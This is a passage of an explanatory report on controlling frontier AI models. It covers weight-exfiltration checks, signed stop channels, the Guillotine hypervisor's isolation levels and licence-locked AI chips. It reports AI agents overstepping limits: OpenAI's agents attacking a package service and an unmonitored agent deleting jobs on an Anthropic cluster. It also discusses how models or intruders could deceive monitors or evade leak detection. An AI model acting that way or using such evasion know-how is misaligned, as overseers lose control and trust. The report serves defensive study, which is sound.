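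In tests on four models, this method quickly caught simulated intruders who did not know the seed. Some who knew it and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 answers. An intruder sending 0.03 bits per token would need 169 years to steal a terabyte through a thousand customers' accounts, each receiving about 50 tokens a second. But the same intruder could steal a 256-bit encryption key through a single account in less than three minutes.

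As with the Pump for military networks, small secrets get much less protection than large ones, and some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can reveal certain research methods in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen. A rival with enough computing power could then train a similar model without stealing any weights.

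The check also works only if the intruder has tampered with the server. It does not help if the model itself reveals its weights in its normal behaviour, because the trusted server would reproduce the same answer.

By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype on its production traffic to check whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all of its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. These checks may be easier for companies to justify because they catch ordinary errors as well as thefts.

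### Stopping needs much less bandwidth than watching

A stop command has to identify the system, state the order, and include a serial number so that nobody can record the command and reuse it later. With a digital signature, the command is a few hundred bytes long. Even at 10 kbit/s, 300 bytes arrive in about a quarter of a second. A signed reply confirming that the system has stopped is just as small.

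The operator can therefore send the stop command over its own line, separate from customers' requests, and limit that line to very few possible messages. Engineers can then test every message the line accepts, as with the two-bit code for a nuclear plant. The line also keeps working if an intruder takes over the network that handles requests.

Telemetry is much larger. The answers to a thousand customers total 17 GB a day, and sending one day's answers to supervisors elsewhere over a 10 kbit/s line would take 160 days. Supervisors also want to see the customers' requests and the model's written reasoning, which may be longer than its answers. Any faster line for this telemetry would be another route by which the weights could leave.

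In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so monitors of this kind would have to run inside the enclave.

They could then send out summaries. If a monitor inside gives every answer a one-byte risk score, and each of the thousand customers gets an answer every 30 seconds, the scores take up about 270 bits per second. An intruder who controlled all those bits would need around 950 years to send out a terabyte. Supervisors outside could see when the scores rise and send a stop command, but they would have to trust the monitor or go inside to read the transcripts.

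### The Guillotine design

The measures so far mainly protect a model from thieves. Mickens and colleagues instead address the danger that a model will try to escape or cause harm. They propose running it under a special kind of hypervisor (software that confines other programs and controls their access to a computer's hardware).

On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the programs it confines share processors. A program can sometimes detect what the hypervisor is doing from traces left in the shared circuits, for example by measuring how long an operation takes. Guillotine prevents this by giving each side its own processor cores and memory. The model's cores are not wired to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, or cut their power.

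A model that wants to send data to a network has to go through the hypervisor:

1. The model writes its request in a small area of shared memory.
2. It sends a signal to one of the hypervisor's cores. A filter limits how often it can do this, so it cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with signals.
3. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, carries it out.
4. The hypervisor puts the result in the shared memory for the model to read.

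The same procedure applies to storage and to the graphics processors that do most of a model's calculations. The hypervisor also prevents the model from adding program code while it runs, so that it cannot improve itself.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation, which trade the service and the supervisors' view of the model for safety.

| Level | What happens to the model | What supervisors can still see |
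|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its approved channels. | Everything it sends, receives and stores |
| Probation | It faces tighter limits, extra logging or both. | The same, perhaps in more detail |
| Severed | It loses all its channels, but its cores stay on. | Its memory, and how it reacts to simulated inputs |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables. | Only earlier records |
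| Decapitation | The same, but the switches damage the cables, which staff must replace. | Only earlier records |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment. | Only records kept elsewhere |

"Severed" is often the most useful level for an investigation because it stops the model from affecting anything outside while staff find out what it was doing. Cutting the power would erase the model's working memory, much as resetting the controllers at the Polish heat plant erased their logs.

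Physical disconnection is useful when operators can no longer trust the software, because a model cannot send data through an unplugged cable. Cutting the power is harder because data centres have batteries and generators that start when the grid fails, so a kill switch has to be installed between this backup power and the computers.

### Who can change the level

Seven administrators control Guillotine from a console with its own wiring to the hypervisor. Any three of them can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. A model that tricked four administrators could not free itself, and the three others could still shut it down. The hypervisor can also tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it.

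This automatic tightening matters at night. If each administrator has a 50% chance of responding within ten minutes, there is a 77% chance that at least three will. That would be too unreliable if a vote were the only way to stop the model.

As written, the voting rule lets three administrators impose any stricter level, including immolation. A model or an attacker could therefore cause the destruction of a data centre, and the death of anyone still inside, by deceiving three people. Requiring more votes for irreversible steps would be safer, since going offline already stops the model.

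The console and the hypervisor regularly exchange signals to show that they are working. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. This dead-man timer makes the system safer, but a crashed console disconnects every customer. A direct wire fails less often than the mobile networks that robotaxis use, so false alarms should be rarer. The wire also has to be short, so administrators in another city would need a further link to the console, which the operator would also have to defend.

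### What exists so far

*Guillotine* is a design, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements. Some of the other measures are further along.

| Measure | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth limits | Anthropic has used them since 2025. |
| Hardware cap on outbound data | The SL5 draft requires one. |
| Checking that the model wrote each answer | Anthropic runs a prototype on production traffic. |
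| Running models in isolated environments | Anthropic planned in October to start soon. |
| AI chips that shield weights from the rest of the computer | Nvidia's Blackwell chips do so in part, but they depend on the main processor and are not meant to resist physical attacks. |
| Separate cores for the hypervisor, graded isolation and kill switches | Mickens and colleagues have published a design. |

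### Cost and speed

Guillotine would probably slow a model down, because every request to a graphics processor has to pass through the hypervisor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token and makes 500 such requests per token. If the hypervisor adds 10 microseconds to every request, each token takes 25 milliseconds, and the company needs a quarter more hardware for the same output.

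Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They suggest that governments require Guillotine for the most dangerous models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. Reduced liability could persuade a company worried about lawsuits, but a company competing closely with rivals may care more about the lost speed. The SL5 Task Force proposes preparing now and switching on the full protection only when a company decides it needs it.

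### The supervising software as a target

The hypervisor reads every request the model makes, so a model could try to attack it with a malicious one, as OpenAI's models attacked the package service in July 2026. Mickens and colleagues argue that Guillotine's hypervisor can be simpler than an ordinary one, because separate hardware handles many of the tasks. They want engineers to prove mathematically that its code is free of certain errors, which researchers have done for other small operating systems. If the hypervisor detects a fault in itself, it restarts offline.

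Such a proof would not cover the detector, which decides whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a "black box" and leave its design open. If it is another AI model, the supervised model may be able to deceive it without breaking the hypervisor.

Guillotine also conflicts with the SL5 draft over access to the model's memory. The SL5 draft calls for chips that hide the weights from the rest of the computer, so that an intruder there cannot steal them, while Guillotine calls for a hypervisor that can inspect everything. An intruder who took over the hypervisor could copy the weights, so a data centre that used Guillotine would still need a limit on outbound data that the hypervisor could not change.

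### Insiders

Someone with legitimate access can bypass many of these defences. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and the SL5 draft requires two people in the most protected areas at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to stop a state's spies, and suggest governments may have to help.

The damage an insider can do depends on whether they copy a model's weights or only gain access to the model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use its unreleased Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from running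 the model.

AI agents can also be insider threats. The same summary describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters. An employee's main agent had started this agent with permission checks switched off, and nothing was monitoring it. The SL5 draft classes models that sabotage research or copy themselves as an insider threat, but does not yet include measures designed specifically for them.

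### Copies held elsewhere

Companies often run the same model in several places, and a thief can target the least secure one. Anthropic's February report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places where customers can use its main models. If four hosts each independently had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one would be almost 8%.

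*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that weights are no safer than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop corporate spies at those companies. But Anthropic's February report lists corporate espionage among the threats it protects against, and describes controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Outsiders can't easily test either position. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds providers whose security varies, and as its restrictions on ordinary access make the weights more attractive to steal.

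Extra copies also make a model harder to stop, since flooding one data centre does not affect a copy in another. Mickens and colleagues want the law to require every dangerous model to run under a Guillotine-style hypervisor, with inspectors to check compliance. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, but someone who stole a model would not. This is one reason some researchers want chips to stop working without a valid licence.

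## AI chips that stop when their licence expires

A thief who copies a model's weights still needs AI chips to run them. If those chips needed regular permission from a regulator to keep working, the regulator could stop the stolen copy, wherever it was, by withholding permission. A government could also halt a model without the vendor's help, which the June 2026 shutdown relied on.

Researchers call this offline licensing. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) and the American think tank CNAS (2024) both explored it in January 2024. The United States had restricted exports of its best AI chips since October 2022, but a smuggled chip worked as well as a legal one. RAND's researchers asked whether chips with built-in limits could be exempt from the restrictions.

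### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a design that might work on existing chips. A licence is a small file that contains a chip's serial number, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The issuer, normally a regulator, signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip, holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

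1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
2. It checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the serial number is its own.
3. It checks that the licence's number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
4. It permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and requests another licence.

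Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The owner could make the licence last about two weeks by running the chip at half speed, but the chip would do no more work in total.

The chip stops when its licence expires rather than when it receives a stop command, because no command can reliably reach a smuggled chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet.

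### Numbered licences and random numbers

The third step needs memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't rewrite. Chips can provide this with tiny fuses that each burn only once. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses.

A chip without such a memory could generate a large random number each time it needs a licence. The issuer signs a licence containing that number, and the chip accepts only that licence. The next request uses a different number, so the old licence no longer works.

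The issuer can prepare numbered licences without receiving anything from the chips, so an isolated data centre needs only an inward link or someone to carry the licences in on a USB drive. With random numbers, the data centre has to send a message out before each licence can come in.

The outward message prevents stockpiling, because an owner can't save an answer to a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet. Numbered licences can be saved, so an owner could keep running the chip after the issuer stops sending them. Petrie suggests that the issuer could withhold new licences until it receives signed proof that the chip has used its earlier ones. That proof also has to leave the data centre, so an issuer with only an inward link has to send few licences at a time and rely on inspectors.

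### Carrying licences into a data centre

A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, which leaves 36 bytes of a 100-byte licence for the two numbers and the allowance. A month's licences for 100,000 chips then total 10 MB, which a technician can carry in by hand or an inward data diode can deliver in under a second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes delivering licences digitally or on physical media.

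Licences are much safer to let into an isolated system than software updates. A licence has a short, fixed format that a filter can enforce, and it affects only whether a chip runs, not what it computes.

The licence period determines how long a system can keep running after the issuer withdraws permission. The table assumes 100,000 chips running at full speed. It also assumes that each chip holds one licence at a time and has 100 spare fuses, and that each licence burns one fuse.

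| Licence period | Data carried in per year | Longest run after the last licence | Fuses last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3.65 GB | One day | 100 days |
| One week | 520 MB | One week | Almost 2 years |
| One month | 120 MB | One month | Over 8 years |

In practice the chips would probably run for longer, because the data centre would hold spare licences. It needs them for restarts, since a chip using Petrie's firmware design loses any unused allowance when it is switched off. With monthly licences and three spares, a chip could run for up to four months after the issuer stopped renewing.

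Even one month is far too long to wait in an emergency like the Hugging Face breach, which took OpenAI's agents less than a week. Licences are better suited to slower problems, such as a stolen model or a government that breaks an agreement to pause AI development. The operator still needs a fast stop command for its own systems.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats a single check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits of future chips. Each "security block" has its own allowance counter, random number generator and copy of the issuer's public key. It also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as steering data left or right. The block stops doing this task when its allowance reaches zero, and the allowance resets to zero whenever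 the chip loses power.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip the size of Nvidia's H100.

The large number of blocks makes physical tampering harder. An attacker who could disable a block without damaging the circuits around it 99.9% of the time would almost always defeat a chip with a single block. If the attacker had to disable all 10,000, the chance of ending up with a working chip would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

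This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A design flaw shared by all the blocks could open them all at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use numbered licences instead of random numbers, in case someone tampers with the random number generators.

Other blocks could avoid cryptography. In one version, a block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret and have to guess about 25 bits of the next answer. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying all the combinations takes about a year.

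Separate blocks also need separate licences. If each licence is 100 bytes, a chip with 10,000 blocks needs 1 MB of licences, and 100,000 such chips need 100 GB a month. That still fits on one drive, but sending it over a 1 Mbit/s link would take more than nine days.

Petrie estimates that the random numbers add up to about 10 kB of outgoing data and acknowledges that this may worry the owners of air-gapped data centres. The worry is reasonable, because no filter can tell random numbers from encrypted stolen data. If each of 100,000 chips sends 10 kB a month, the total is 1 GB a month, and an intruder who used all of it would need 83 years to leak a terabyte of weights. With daily licences, it would take less than three years. The theft should become obvious much sooner, because a licence signed for a false number doesn't work and the chips would halt. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit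 into two of the random numbers, so its theft might halt only two blocks.

### Stolen keys, lost keys and altered chips

Anyone who steals the issuer's private key can write valid licences for any chip that trusts it, and those chips can run indefinitely. If the issuer loses the key or goes offline, every chip stops once its allowance runs out. An enemy might destroy the key to disable a country's AI data centres without physically attacking them.

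Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. Suppose, for example, that there are three regulators, and that each year each has a 1% chance of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Thieves can forge licences | Nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 1 in a million |
| All three | 1 in a million | 3% |
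| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring two of three keys protects fairly well against both dangers. The issuer can also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all.

Early renewal helps with shorter outages. If chips receive their next licence a week before they need it, a problem at the issuer has to last more than a week before any chip stops. However, chips can also run for up to a week longer after the issuer withdraws permission.

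Large training runs are more fragile because thousands of chips work on the same calculation, and one halted chip can hold up the rest. If each monthly renewal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a run on 10,000 chips has about a 10% chance of being interrupted each month.

Guarding the key and refusing to renew licences don't help if someone alters the chip to ignore licences. In the firmware design, the easiest way to do this may be to steal the chip manufacturer's signing key, because whoever holds it can install firmware that lacks the licence check. In the 2025 design, someone at the factory could add a hidden bypass. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the approved design.

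Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. The design's more ambitious goal is to also stop a state that openly seizes chips and works on them in its own laboratories.

### When the signature scheme breaks

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. That assumption looked less safe after the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand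 quantum computers.

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme that is not one of the post-quantum standards. It is not publicly known whether the new weaknesses affect ECDSA. A chip can stay in use for five years or more, and its signature scheme has to withstand any attack that mathematicians or AI models discover in that time. Anyone who learns how to break the scheme could forge licences, and the issuer couldn't stop them by switching to a new key of the same type.

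The issuer therefore needs a way to replace the signature scheme in chips that customers already own. In the firmware design, the manufacturer can do this by sending an update with a new public key and a new method of checking signatures. But the chip also checks the manufacturer's signature on the update. If licences and updates use the same broken scheme, an attacker can forge an update that removes the licence check, so updates should use a different scheme. After an update, the chip also has to refuse older firmware, or its owner could reinstall the vulnerable version.

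An update route is a danger because anyone who controls it can replace the issuer's key with their own. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by wiring the public key permanently into the circuit, but then the issuer can't replace it either. Petrie therefore proposes using several signature schemes on each chip from the start, some of them resistant to quantum computers. If four schemes each protect a quarter of the blocks, breaking one leaves three-quarters of the blocks locked and the chip unusable. The issuer can't restore the broken quarter, so the protection weakens each time someone breaks another scheme.

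Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The smallest in ML-DSA, a NIST standard, take 2,420 bytes. A single licence per chip would be about 2.5 kB, or 250 MB a month for 100,000 chips, which is still easy to carry. Separate licences for 10,000 blocks on every chip would total 2.5 TB and take almost six hours to send over a diode at one gigabit per second.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Someone who stole a model's weights could try to remove those safeguards, then use the model to look for a way to forge licences for the chips it runs on.

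### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, opposes building any such control into them. In the summer of 2025, it faced pressure from two governments. A US lawmaker had proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and refuse to start in some cases, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, which Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls.

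In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the Chinese allegation and rejected the American idea. He argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, so an attacker who could switch them off could do enormous damage. Reber also thought a kill switch would destroy foreign customers' trust in American technology.

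Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber contrasted it with software that customers knowingly install and control, and compared a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps.

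Some of these objections apply poorly to offline licensing. The customer would know about the licence, and the chip doesn't have to accept commands from the internet. The public key stored on the chip is useless to a thief, whereas the Clipper Chip's stored keys could expose private messages. Supporters also point to similar hardware checks in existing products. In its January 2024 report, CNAS gave iPhones, Google's data centres and some games as examples.

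The single point of failure is a stronger objection. Splitting the key among several regulators makes theft less likely, but a decision or mistake by those regulators could still stop every chip. Limiting licences to large data-centre chips would exempt most scanners and radar systems, though not a hospital that uses an AI model in the cloud. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also treats a complete shutdown as too drastic, because it would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes circuits that slow the AI down instead.

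*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defends a more modest goal. It proposes that chips deactivate or limit themselves if moved to an unauthorised place. It accepts that firmware won't be perfectly secure, but argues that it only has to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. This is reasonable for smuggling, where every disabled chip helps, but less reassuring for a dangerous model that could run on the few thousand chips whose owners got around the lock.

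Supporters have no easy way to win foreign buyers' trust. Outside experts can inspect a published design for hidden backdoors, but a foreign buyer would still depend on the issuer's goodwill. China's questions about the H20 show that even the suspicion of a remote switch can cause trouble for a supplier. In December 2024, CNAS suggested exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions as a commercial incentive. Buyers might accept a licensed chip if they could get no other advanced chips, but probably not if they had a choice of suppliers.

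### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can report its location without anyone being able to turn it off, though people often discuss location checks and remote disabling together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, also listed them as separate priorities at a 2025 conference, according to FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025).

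One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent must have come from within 1,500 km of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer.

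Such a check needs a live two-way connection. A chip behind an air gap or a data diode can't reply, so this method conflicts with isolation much more than a numbered licence does. The check also gives the issuer no way to stop the chip.

A government could combine location checks with an off-switch. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes chips that must prove their location to function. Every air-gapped chip would then need an exception or some other way to prove where it is.

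Lawmakers introduced the US Chip Security Act in May 2025. As drafted, it would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips through data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). None of these methods stops a chip, but inspections and company statements could work at an air-gapped site.

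The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor, recalled in November that when he discussed the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

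In November the Senate was considering adding three chip-security bills, including the Act, to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The best known of them would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A few days later Senator Jim Banks said that the defence bill also included legislation by Tom Cotton, the Chip Security Act's Senate sponsor (IANS, 2026, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

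### What engineers have built so far

Several of the necessary parts exist, but work on combining them is less advanced. Nvidia's H100 already checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuses older versions, and engineers have designed signature-checking circuits small enough to fit inside a security block. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware location tracking and hardware limits on chip use its lowest readiness rating, meaning that neither had a working prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* found in July 2026 that hardware enforcement still consisted mostly of policy proposals. Petrie's two designs are also proposals, with no test results from a real chip.

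A faulty firmware release could remove the licence check from every chip whose owner installed it and refused later updates. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021. It had limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could reach customers within a year and a hardware version in two to four years. Older chips without the locks would still be in use by then. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide a quarter of the total after 20 months and about 6% after 40. That 6% would equal all the computing power that existed when the first locked chips went on sale, because the total would be 16 times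 as large.
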